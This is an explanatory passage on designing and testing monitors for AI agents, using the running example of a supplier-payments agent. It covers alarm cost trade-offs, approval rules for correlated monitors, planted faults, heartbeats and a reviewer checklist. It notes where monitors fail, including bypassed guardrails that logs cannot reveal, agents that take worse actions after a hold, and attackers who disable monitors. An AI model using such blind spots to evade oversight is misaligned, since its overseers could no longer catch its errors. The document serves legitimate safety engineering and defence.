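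Both kinds of guarantee also assume that future cases resemble those used for calibration. *CURA* (2026) certified an alarm threshold for agents that operate computers. The same threshold produced three times the false-alarm rate on a different, more capable agent. If a new version of the payments agent had the same effect, 100 false alarms a day would become 300, more than the reviewer can handle.

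### When an intervention changes what happens next

The calculations so far assume that a hold affects only the payment held. But an agent may respond to a hold by doing something worse than the original mistake. Ray gives a two-step example. Two systems produce the same logs when nothing blocks them, and a judge scores their actions equally well. If a gate blocks the first action, one system stops safely, but the other may propose a new violation, which the gate must also block to keep that system safe. No analysis of the original logs could reveal this difference, because it appears only after a block.

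Ray's solution adds any later costs a hold causes to the cost of the hold itself. Suppose a hold leads the agent to take actions that cost another $30 on average, such as sending the supplier a second request and then paying twice. Holding a payment is then worthwhile only if the chance that it is faulty is above 1.0%, instead of 0.4%.

In reruns of 949 test episodes, a strict gate reduced the number of successful attacks on an agent from 45 to 4. It also blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the task completion rate fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With a lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22, a difference that could be due to chance.

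Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured both effects of interrupting an agent. Let r be the share of failing runs that an intervention rescues, and s the share of successful runs that it ruins. If a share p of runs would fail without it, intervening raises the success rate only when

p > s / (r + s)

In one study, a model trained to predict failure had an AUROC of 0.94 and could either undo the agent's last action or add a warning. On a question-answering test, these interventions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to about 38%. Another agent lost two or three points, and a third was almost unaffected. In a trial on 50 household tasks, 89% of runs failed without help (p). The interventions rescued 12% of those runs (r) but spoiled 56% of the runs that would have succeeded (s). The failure rate was therefore above the break-even point of 82%, and in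 the full test the interventions raised the success rate by 2.8 points. The trial's value for s is rough, since only about one run in ten succeeded without help, but even a rough trial can reveal a large loss before deployment.

For payments, p is only 0.2%. If the monitor gets 18 faulty payments corrected each day but more than 18 of the 100 payments it wrongly holds are never sent, fewer suppliers are paid correctly than with no monitor.

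A failure prediction can also be correct and still lead to the wrong action. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agents to the same point in a task and tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Among cases with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was best in 46%, and quitting was best in 48% because the expert could no longer save the task. Both kinds of case occurred at every level of predicted risk, so no threshold could separate them. Making the predicted probabilities more accurate did not help, but training the monitor to predict the value of the handover itself did. On 300 new tasks with a real handover to a stronger model, this monitor handed over less often than one based on failure risk (35% of the time versus 48%), and more tasks succeeded (45% versus 37%).

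Coding agents show why the two predictions differ. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, distinguish failures on problems that are too hard for the agent from those due to one unlucky attempt. A retry is likely to help only with the latter. On 500 software issues, their predictors reached an AUROC of about 0.62 using the agent's actions during the run. A score based only on how many other models had failed the issue reached 0.92. The predictors' alarms therefore mostly marked hard issues and weak models. Shi and Assunção note that restarts triggered by an earlier predictor, Fail-Fast, raised the success rate by only 0.2 points. Yet *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that the same method reduced token use by 14.6% to 20.4%, with a 5% false-alarm rate. The restarts are therefore much more useful for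 reducing a company's bill than for solving more issues.

### RESCUE: alarms that cost more than they saved

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors directly with never intervening. It used two AI models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The arm had 220 steps for each task. Of 1,562 ordinary runs, 262 failed, all because time ran out.

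During each run, the researchers saved the complete state of the robot and its controller every 8 or 10 steps. They later restored these states and, from each one, tried both continuing the task and running a fixed recovery routine, in which the robot froze, released anything it was holding, pulled back and then resumed the task. Repeating this with small random disturbances produced 128,340 branches. To check that states were restored accurately, they replayed 3,000 of them without changes, and all reproduced the original movement exactly.

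The branches show the last point at which a failing run could still be recovered, defined as the last saved state from which some available action succeeds at least half the time. In the harder tasks, 66 of OpenVLA-OFT's runs failed. Of these, 14 had such a point if the robot just continued, at a median of step 44, and 33 had one with the recovery routine, at a median of step 64. But for π0.5 the routine recovered no more runs than continuing did, and for a deliberately weakened version of OpenVLA-OFT it reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87. A deadline based on the last recoverable point therefore has to specify the recovery method.

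Most alarms came too late for the run to be saved by continuing it. This is weaker evidence against the monitors than it seems, because the last recoverable point often comes early. With OpenVLA-OFT, an alarm at a random time would also be too late in about 73% of recoverable failures.

An alarm can still save time by ending a hopeless attempt. The researchers calculated the cost of stopping the robot, resetting the scene and trying again, with one reset as the unit of cost. They set the price of time so that a typical successful run cost a tenth of a reset. Stopping then costs the same as never intervening when the false-alarm rate is

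f* = p/(1 − p) × d·c·(T_f − t_d) / (1 + c·(t_a − T_s) + C)

The values below are for OpenVLA-OFT on the harder tasks, with a monitor that raises an alarm when the robot's hand has hardly moved for some time:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of runs that fail | 13.7% |
| d | Share of failing runs that the monitor stops | 87.9% |
| c | Cost of one step, in resets | about 0.001 |
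| T_f | Length of a failing run if nothing stops it | 220 steps |
| t_d | Average time of an alarm in a failing run | step 133 |
| t_a | Average time of a false alarm | step 62 |
| T_s | Average length the wrongly stopped runs would have had | 116 steps |
| C | Expected cost of completing a task without intervening | 0.297 resets |
| f* | Break-even false-alarm rate | 1.01% |

The numerator is the time saved by stopping failures early. The denominator is the time lost to a false alarm, which is one reset plus a new attempt, minus the steps left in the stopped run. The formula is the same as for payments, with B and W calculated from the robot's timetable.

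The monitor's threshold was meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate on new runs was 7.25%, about seven times the break-even rate. Each completed task took 0.0835 more resets than with no monitor, an increase of 28%. For π0.5, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual false-alarm rate was 7.04%.

A better detector could raise only slightly more false alarms before it did worse than never intervening. Even one that recognised every failure at the first step would reach that limit when 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs had false alarms, depending on the controller and on when the false alarms came. Catching a failure saves at most 220 steps, equivalent to about 0.23 resets, while a false alarm wastes the equivalent of about 1.2 resets. The limit is 45% in the payments example because catching a fault there is worth 250 wrongful holds.

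The usual tests did not reveal the problem. The researchers compared five kinds of monitor in 15 combinations of monitor and test set. On five common measures of detection and timing, the monitors passed in 61 of 75 verdicts, but none of the 15 combinations had a demonstrably lower cost than never intervening. The 75 verdicts overlap, so they are not independent evidence. Some of the good scores also had a trivial explanation. Every failure lasted exactly 220 steps, so counting steps over the whole run separated failures from successes perfectly.

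Comparing the monitors with random alarms was too easy a test. Five of the 15 combinations did better than random alarms at the same rate, but so did a monitor the researchers had deliberately reversed. A rule that used no observations and stopped every run at step 168 was only 0.0038 resets worse than never intervening, while the monitor that watched for progress was much worse.

The researchers then chose thresholds to minimise cost instead of aiming for 5% false alarms. In five of eight cases, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on new runs, which made the monitor equivalent to never intervening. One of the other three showed a slight saving, but it was too small to distinguish from chance.

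With weakened controllers that failed more often, a monitor that reads the controller's internal signals did better than never intervening in three of six tests. The largest improvement was 0.043 resets per task, in a test where 34% of runs failed. Responding to alarms with the recovery routine instead of a reset also reduced the extra loss by a factor of 3 to 13, but not enough to show a benefit with the two full-strength controllers.

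### The cost model as part of the requirement

RESCUE shows that never intervening can be the best policy, but this result depends on the penalties the researchers chose. Increasing the penalty for time, so that a typical run counted as half a reset instead of a tenth, did not change the result for the progress monitor. Including damage could change it, because a failed run in the simulation wastes time but breaks nothing. Under the formula, the same monitor, with its 7.25% false-alarm rate, would break even with never intervening if every failed run also did damage equivalent to about 0.6 of a reset and the alarm came early enough to prevent it. A real robot arm that drops a glass bottle could easily do more damage than that.

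A requirement to "choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost" therefore leaves the main decision to whoever assigns a cost to each kind of error. If those costs are wrong, a monitor that never intervenes can meet the requirement. Suppose the payments company makes suppliers bear the loss from wrong payments, and counts only $100 of its own staff time for each missed fault. Catching 18 faults a day then saves the company $1,800, while 100 wrongful holds cost $2,000. By this calculation, the company should switch the monitor off, although suppliers would lose about $90,000 more each day.

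The requirement should therefore state the cost of a miss and of a wrongful hold, whose losses those figures include, and what fault rate they assume. It should also require that using the monitor cost less per day than never intervening. For the payments monitor, that limit is $100,000 a day. If the fault rate fell to one in 50,000, the limit would be $1,000, and false alarms alone would cost about $2,000. The company would then have to find a cheaper response to alarms or a more selective monitor.

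Average costs are a poor guide to rare disasters. One fraudulent payment of $2 million in ten years adds about $550 a day to the average cost, but it might bankrupt a small company. For such losses, a minimum detection rate or a compulsory check makes more sense than a price, and the company can still use prices to choose among the monitors that meet that requirement.

### Approval rules for several monitors

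A company can often improve the trade-off by using several monitors that draw on different information. The gain depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of faults and raise false alarms on 1% of healthy payments, and the company holds a payment if either monitor flags it. The pair misses 1% of faults if their errors are independent, but still misses 10% if they always miss the same ones. Either way, the pair's false-alarm rate is between 1% and 2%.

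*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) studies how to combine monitors' verdicts when the monitors may err together. Each monitor approves or rejects a proposed action, and an approval rule decides whether the action goes ahead based on which monitors approved it. A rule is *safe* if it lets no bad action through, and *live* if it never blocks a good one. As with soundness and transparency, a trivial rule can meet either condition alone.

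Whether one rule can be both depends on two lists. The first contains every set of monitors that might wrongly approve the same bad action. The second contains every set that might wrongly reject the same good action, or fail to answer. Let A be any set on the first list, R any set on the second, and M the set of all monitors. A safe and live rule exists exactly when

A ∪ R ≠ M for every A and every R

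In other words, for every such pair, at least one monitor must belong to neither set. Suppose instead that some A and R together include every monitor. If the monitors in R wrongly reject a good payment, only monitors in A approve it, and a live rule must still execute it. But the same monitors might wrongly approve a bad payment, which a safe rule must refuse. The approvals are the same in both cases, so no rule can be both safe and live.

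If the condition holds, a simple rule that works is to execute the action unless all the approvals come from within a single set A on the first list. This rule is safe by construction. It is also live, because whichever set R wrongly rejects a good action, the remaining approvals don't all fit inside any one A, so the action is still executed. With three monitors, any one of which may be wrong, the rule is a majority vote. With only two monitors, either of which may be wrong, no rule is both safe and live.

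Zanolini tested twelve monitors on supplier payments, pairing each of four small language models with each of three sources: the invoice email, the company's supplier record and the supplier's own portal. Monitors that read the same source tended to approve the same bad payments, so four approvals based on the same invoice email were little better than one. Wrongful rejections were spread across the sources. Zanolini therefore proposed executing a payment only if monitors reading at least two different sources approved it, regardless of how many others objected.

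On new data, the two-source rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best voting rule, a weighted vote with weights fitted to earlier data, blocked 7.4%, and a simple majority blocked 57%. The two-source rule and the weighted vote each let through about 0.1% of bad payments. At these rates, the company in the running example would wrongly hold about 90 payments a day with the two-source rule and about 740 with the weighted vote. It should hold fewer in practice, because Zanolini filled the test with difficult cases.

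The condition for a safe and live rule did not hold for the twelve monitors. In one kind of case, ten of them tended to reject correct payments, and the other two had both read the invoice. Zanolini had set the criteria for success before collecting the data, and reports the result as a failure of the worst-case claim. Adding a thirteenth monitor, an ordinary program that compares the payment with the supplier record, made the condition hold for the cases tested. The two-source rule then blocked 0.6% of correct payments, while the best vote blocked 5.8%.

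The extra program would approve all 20 of the payments agent's faulty payments a day, because it compares them with the incorrect record. The two-source rule still stops them if the invoice and the portal show the right account. But if the company copies its records from the portal, a fraudster who changes the details there, as in Baltimore, also changes the records. The rule must then count the portal and the records as one source.

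## Testing the monitor and keeping it working

Suppose the payments company adds a second monitor, which raises an alarm only if someone changes many suppliers' bank records at once. A fraudster with access to the whole supplier file might do this, but perhaps not for years. After a month without alarms, the company can't tell whether the file is safe or the monitor has stopped working, because the alarm log would be empty either way.

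It is easier to tell whether the main payments monitor is running. It raises about 118 alarms a day, so if they come at random, the chance of an hour without any is below 1%. Its false alarms also show that it is running. A silent monitor is hardest to assess when faults are rare and it seldom raises false alarms.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 failures in an AI assistant system that Wu owns and runs. Each went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In one, a malformed character crashed a watchdog script, which stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. In another, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days. The operating system was blocking both the backups and some of the tools Wu used to find the cause, and the diagnostic software recorded the tools' empty output as normal. The software now records "access denied" separately. A payments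 monitor needs the same distinction so that it doesn't treat a bank's failure to respond to a name check as a match.

### Planting faults

A test without faults cannot show that a monitor detects them. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested a monitor for a neural network that recognises pedestrians in a driving simulator. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but an inactive monitor would also have raised none. The test also included 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. The network failed in 31 of these, and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. It missed the other two because its rule did not cover cases where the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as a different object, such as a statue.

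A company that tests its monitor on real payments may happen to include no faulty ones. If one payment in 500 is faulty, a random sample of 500 contains no faults 37% of the time. A larger sample helps only if someone can find the faults in it without relying on the monitor. The tester therefore has to create faults deliberately and count how many the monitor catches.

Suppose it catches all of 300 planted faults. If its true miss rate is m and the faults are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − m)³⁰⁰. The highest miss rate that still gives the monitor a 5% chance of a perfect score comes from

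(1 − m)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives m ≈ 1.0%. The tester can then state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 1%. For n faults, all caught, the limit is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 faults. A single miss among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. Yang and Wang's two misses in 31 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 19%, and their 100 runs without a false alarm with a false-alarm rate of up to 3%. For the payments agent, 3% would mean about 300 wrongful holds a day.

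If a monitor must miss at most 10% of faults, the company can verify this with only 29 planted faults, provided the monitor catches them all. But a monitor that meets the requirement by missing only 5% would catch all 29 only about 23% of the time. To avoid rejecting good monitors, the company should plant more faults and decide in advance how many misses to allow.

The limit on the miss rate applies only to the kinds of fault in the test. If all 300 test faults are mistyped account numbers and a quarter of real faults are fraud, the overall miss rate could still be about 26%. Dividing the 300 equally among five kinds gives 60 faults and a limit of about 5% for each kind. The faults should also differ within each kind, because 300 copies of the same typing error are closer to one test than to 300.

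### Planted faults in AI agents

In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in five applications, each run by a team of three to five AI agents. One application answers questions from a database, and another writes books. Software between the agents and their tools delayed or corrupted replies, sent tasks to the wrong agent, or turned a guardrail's refusal into an approval. Each application processed five inputs once without a fault and once with each kind of fault, which produced 25 clean runs and 250 faulty ones. The researchers compared every faulty run with the clean run on the same input to check that the fault had taken effect.

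Five language models then read a log of each finished run and ranked the possible faults, with "no fault" as one option. Here are the results for the smallest model, the largest of the four Qwen models, and the strongest model tested:

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a clean run | 1 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Ranked the right fault first | 15.6% | 17.2% | 24.8% |
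| Had a tool error among its top three | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Had a bypassed guardrail among its top three | 0 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

Qwen3-14B looks nearly perfect when judged only on the clean runs, but on the faulty runs it ranked the right fault first only about twice as often as random guessing would. These figures are not miss rates for a live monitor, because naming a fault is harder than raising an alarm and a live monitor would have to work from an unfinished log.

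The guardrail result matters most for testing monitors, because a guardrail is itself a monitor. When it wrongly approves a request, the log looks the same as after a correct approval. Giving the models a clean run of the same input for comparison raised Qwen3-14B's recognition of oversized replies by 55 percentage points, but no model got better at spotting the bypassed guardrail. A company therefore can't judge a monitor's approvals by reading its log. It needs test cases where the right answer is known beforehand, which planted faults provide.

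### Faults that are too easy to find

A planted fault is a poor test of a monitor if signs of the planting reveal it. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires that a planted fault match a documented kind of failure, that the faulty runs otherwise resemble clean ones, and that no simple check can find the fault from traces of its construction. It also requires that the fault's label not depend on any detector and that people confirm the fault is real.

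Their own planted faults did not meet this standard. In the first set, the editing left a mark that a simple check found every time. A second set removed the mark, but there was too little evidence to settle three of the five conditions. People had not yet validated either set. In a separate test on excessive permissions, one source always put the permission that a task needed at the top of the list. A rule that looked only at position in the list found all 510 unnecessary permissions without a mistake. A payments test would have the same flaw if every planted payment were for $1.

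Good results on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained monitors on healthy runs of AI agents. The main monitor caught 48% to 100% of planted loops, depending on the set of runs. On natural failures, without recalibration, the monitors ranked faulty runs no higher than chance would, and they caught only one of three cases in which an agent made something up. They also missed seven runs in which the agent silently gave up, but a five-line check for a missing final answer caught all seven.

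Dubey had too few natural failures to estimate rates precisely. A planned study of result fabrication needed at least ten cases, but its 55 runs produced only two. The main reason to plant faults is that natural failures are so scarce. Natural failures are still valuable because they show which kinds of fault the testers forgot to plant.

### Testing in live operation

A test before launch is weak evidence of how well a monitor works a year later, so some teams keep planting faults while the system runs. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes an automated process for developing software and grades its planted items by difficulty. It reports that the process caught all the obviously bad items, such as a yield of 999,999%, over 163 rounds. Harder items include real events that are already over and accurate data with a false conclusion. For payments, an easy item would be an account number with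 a missing digit, and a hard one would be a genuine account whose holder has almost the same name as the supplier.

The payments company can do this with little risk by creating a few dummy suppliers and replacing their bank details with those of other accounts it owns. If the monitor misses the fault, the money still goes to one of the company's accounts. The reviewer should not know which cases are planted, so that the exercise tests the reviewer's decision and the cancellation of the payment as well as the alarm. At two planted cases a day, the company would have 300 results after five months.

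Automatic tests can also stop working without anyone noticing. Wu found 67 checks that had run no code for months, because the program looked for the code in the wrong field of a file. With no code to run, the checks always passed. Wu discovered this only after deliberately breaking the system to test a new check, which didn't raise an alarm.

Engineers can check a monitor's tests by disabling parts of the monitor and seeing whether any tests fail. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) describes a control layer for agents that use tools. All 43 of its tests passed on the intact software. The researchers then disabled five protective mechanisms one at a time, and between 2 and 15 tests failed each time. They caution that five changes are too few to prove the tests adequate. Still, if engineers can remove a mechanism without causing any test to fail, they need to add a test for it.

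Each part of a monitor should also be tested with the faults it is meant to catch. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) removed the component that watches actions in progress from a simulated robot system. The system still intercepted 97.2% of unauthorised requests, the same as before, but its detection of violations during an action fell from 58.5% to zero. A test made up only of unauthorised requests would not have revealed that the component was missing. The 58.5% reflects a setting in the simulation, not how well a real detector would perform.

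### How often to test

Safety engineers have long worked with devices that stand idle until an emergency, such as a valve that closes when pressure gets too high. If the valve jams, nobody notices until the pressure rises, so engineers test it at regular intervals. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the usual approximation for the average share of time that such a device is down:

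unavailability ≈ failure rate × test interval / 2

A failure can occur at any point between two tests, so on average the device is down for half the interval before a test reveals the failure. If the company's monitor for mass changes fails once in 500 days and staff test it every 10 days, each failure lasts about 5 days, and the monitor is down about 1% of the time. If staff test it every 50 days, the downtime rises to about 5%.

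The approximation assumes that repairs are quick compared with the test interval, and it overstates the downtime if the interval is long. HSE limits it to devices needed no more than once a year and no more than twice per test interval. The monitor for mass changes meets these limits, but the main payments monitor, with 20 faults a day, does not. The figure is still meaningful for the main monitor because Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* also defines it as the average share of downtime in a test interval. However, the average does not show how the harm is spread over time. If nobody noticed that the alarms had stopped, a five-day failure would let through about 90 faults that the monitor would normally have caught.

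Treating the 1% as the chance that the monitor is down during an attack also assumes that outages and attacks are unrelated. If a fraudster disables the monitor before attacking, that chance is 100%.

Many routine tests reveal only some failures. For example, a test may confirm that the monitor raises an alarm without confirming that it can stop a payment. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, split the calculation in two. If c is the share of failures that the routine test reveals, λ the failure rate, T the routine interval and T′ the interval between full tests, then

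unavailability ≈ c·λT/2 + (1 − c)·λT′/2

If the routine test, run every 10 days, reveals 90% of failures and a full test takes place once a year, the monitor is down about 4.6% of the time instead of 1%. Running the routine test daily reduces this only to 3.7%, because most of the downtime comes from failures that the routine test can't reveal. Running the full test every 50 days, with the routine one still every 10, would reduce it to 1.4%.

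### Heartbeats

A monitor that regularly reports that it is running can reduce the test interval to minutes. In the scheme outlined by Chandra and Toueg, every process periodically sends the others a message that it is alive, which engineers now call a *heartbeat*. For the payments monitor, it could work like this:

1. The monitor sends a heartbeat every minute to a small program on another machine.
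2. If none arrives for three minutes, the program suspects that the monitor has failed.
3. If a late heartbeat then arrives, the program withdraws the suspicion and waits longer next time, say four minutes.

The growing wait can use up the time available to stop a wrong payment. A payment issued just as the monitor fails becomes final 30 minutes later. If the wait has grown to 25 minutes, someone has five minutes left to hold the pending payments, and at 35 minutes some wrong payments are already final. The company should therefore cap the wait, perhaps at ten minutes, and accept an occasional false suspicion. The cap also limits what an attacker can gain by delaying heartbeats.

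A heartbeat shows only that the part that sends it is running. Wu's 67 empty checks could have run while every heartbeat arrived on time. It is better for the monitor to run a made-up faulty record through its real checks every few minutes, and send the heartbeat only if they raise the expected test alarm. This still doesn't test whether the monitor can cancel a payment at the bank, so the company needs the planted payments too.

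### When the heartbeat stops

Once the heartbeat stops, the agent can either carry on without a monitor or stop. Suppose the repair takes five hours:

| | The agent carries on | The agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| What the company keeps | Valid invoices still get paid | No new payment goes to a wrong account |
| What it gives up | Protection against wrong payments | Prompt payment |
| Expected effect | About four wrong payments, nearly all of which the monitor would have caught | About 2,080 late payments |
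| Who could exploit it | A fraudster who disables the monitor before an attack | Anyone who wants to halt the company's payments |

At $5,000 per missed fault, letting the agent carry on costs about $3,750 an hour in faults the monitor would have caught. Stopping it delays about 417 payments an hour, so stopping is cheaper only if a late payment costs less than about $9. By this calculation, which assumes an ordinary fault rate, a company whose suppliers charge high late fees should let the agent carry on. But if someone may have disabled the monitor deliberately, stopping is much safer, and the company should also hold the roughly 208 payments still pending.

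The company can avoid the worst of both by switching to the simple program that pays only unchanged accounts. For the monitor of mass changes, the company could let payments continue but freeze all edits to bank records, which would block the attack with very little disruption.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with something. Such a robot needs a planned stopping sequence, such as setting the load down first, and it must be able to carry out that sequence without the monitor.

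The default also affects the downtime calculation. Lundteigen and Rausand count known downtime as lost protection only if the equipment keeps operating during the repair. If the agent stops during the repair, it loses working time, but this doesn't count as lost protection.

### Watching the watcher

The program that listens for heartbeats can fail too. If the monitor and the listener are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down at the same time 0.01% of the time. But if one in ten of the monitor's failures also disables the listener, perhaps because they share a server, both are down about 0.1% of the time. Adding a third program on the same server would barely improve this. Moving the listener to another machine, with its own power supply and way of reaching staff, would help much more.

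Wu describes a nine-hour outage in which three safeguards failed. A quiet-hours filter suppressed alerts on both channels, including the one meant for emergencies. Another program detected the problem but only wrote a warning in its log, and a restart script reported success without checking. Wu's rule since then has been that an alert must not travel through the system that has failed.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that AI agents used to monitor other agents have the same limitations as the agents they supervise, so the monitors need supervision too. By contrast, a listener that only checks the age of the last heartbeat can be simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly.

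The company can shorten the chain further by having the payment software release payments only while heartbeats arrive. Someone still has to test that payments stop when the heartbeats stop.

People are also useful as a final check. They found about 70% of the silent failures in Wu's collection by looking at what the system had produced. That figure overstates their advantage over automatic tests, because the collection leaves out everything the tests caught. It still supports a low-effort weekly check in which someone phones ten recently paid suppliers and asks whether the money arrived.

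### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The Act does not list paying suppliers as high-risk, so Article 14 probably does not bind the payments company. It is still a useful comparison because it is an attempt to write into law the kind of requirement this company needs.

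Most of the article consists of obligations on the *provider*, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it so that they can detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
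- stay aware that they may rely on its output too readily, and interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The clearest prohibition covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in some police, migration, border and asylum uses. An organisation that never acts on a match complies with this rule.

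The obligations are harder to satisfy by doing nothing, but they concern what people are *able* to do. A provider could supply a clear alarm screen and a working stop button, and the people in charge could still take a day to respond. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring organisations to monitor the high-risk systems they use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

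Article 14 sets no deadline for detecting an anomaly or stopping the system, no maximum miss rate or false-alarm rate, and no interval for testing the stop function. It also does not require the system to resume operating after a wrongful stop. Exact numbers would be hard to write into a law that covers both medical devices and recruitment software, and the article says oversight should match the risks, the system's autonomy and its context. Technical standards and contracts therefore have to supply the numbers.

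The Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, normally 15 days at most. But the deadline runs from when the provider or user becomes aware of the incident, so an organisation that detects an incident late can report it late and still comply. A restoration clause that starts from the alarm has the same weakness.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 was to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Article 113 of the current consolidated text gives the dates in force.

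### A checklist for the reviewer

Test results can go out of date. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) suggest asking what could later make each claim in a system's safety case false. A safety case is the documented argument that the system is safe enough to use. For each possible cause, engineers specify what to monitor, how to judge it and what triggers a response. For example, tests of a self-driving car assume that the test vehicle resembles the cars on the road, so engineers should track every later change to those cars. The payments company's tests depend on the bank's name check, so the company should plant a new round of faults whenever that check changes.

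A reviewer can apply the same suspicion to each clause of the monitor's requirements:

| Clause | Evidence of compliance | Sign of compliance only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Few wrongful holds | A month of live payments in which someone checked every hold | The figure comes from a test in which the monitor raised no alarms |
| Detection | Planted faults of every listed kind, with the number caught and the 95% limit for each | The test contained no faults, or the company counts only faults that the monitor found |
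| Deadlines | Times from the issue of each wrong payment to its alarm and cancellation, including at night | The clock starts at the alarm, or the report gives only averages |
| Power to intervene | Planted payments that the bank confirms it cancelled | The monitor's log shows a block, but nobody has asked the bank |
| Restoration | For each faulty payment, the dates on which the record became right and the supplier got the money | The company reports only the share of alarms that staff have closed |
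| Return to work | A drill in which the agent stopped, restarted and cleared its backlog | Staff have tested the stop button but never a restart |
| Alarm threshold | The monitor's daily cost next to the cost of never intervening, at the current fault rate | The report gives only accuracy, or leaves out the suppliers' losses |
| Failure of the monitor | A drill in which someone switched the monitor off unannounced and timed the response | The heartbeat comes from a program that runs no checks |
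| Changes | New tests after each change to the agent, the monitor or the bank's checks | The last test is older than the last change |

A reviewer with time for only one test should have someone enter a wrong bank account for a dummy supplier, without warning the staff, and then follow the payment. In one afternoon, this tests the alarm, the decision, the cancellation, the correction of the record and the second payment, and reveals any step that didn't happen.
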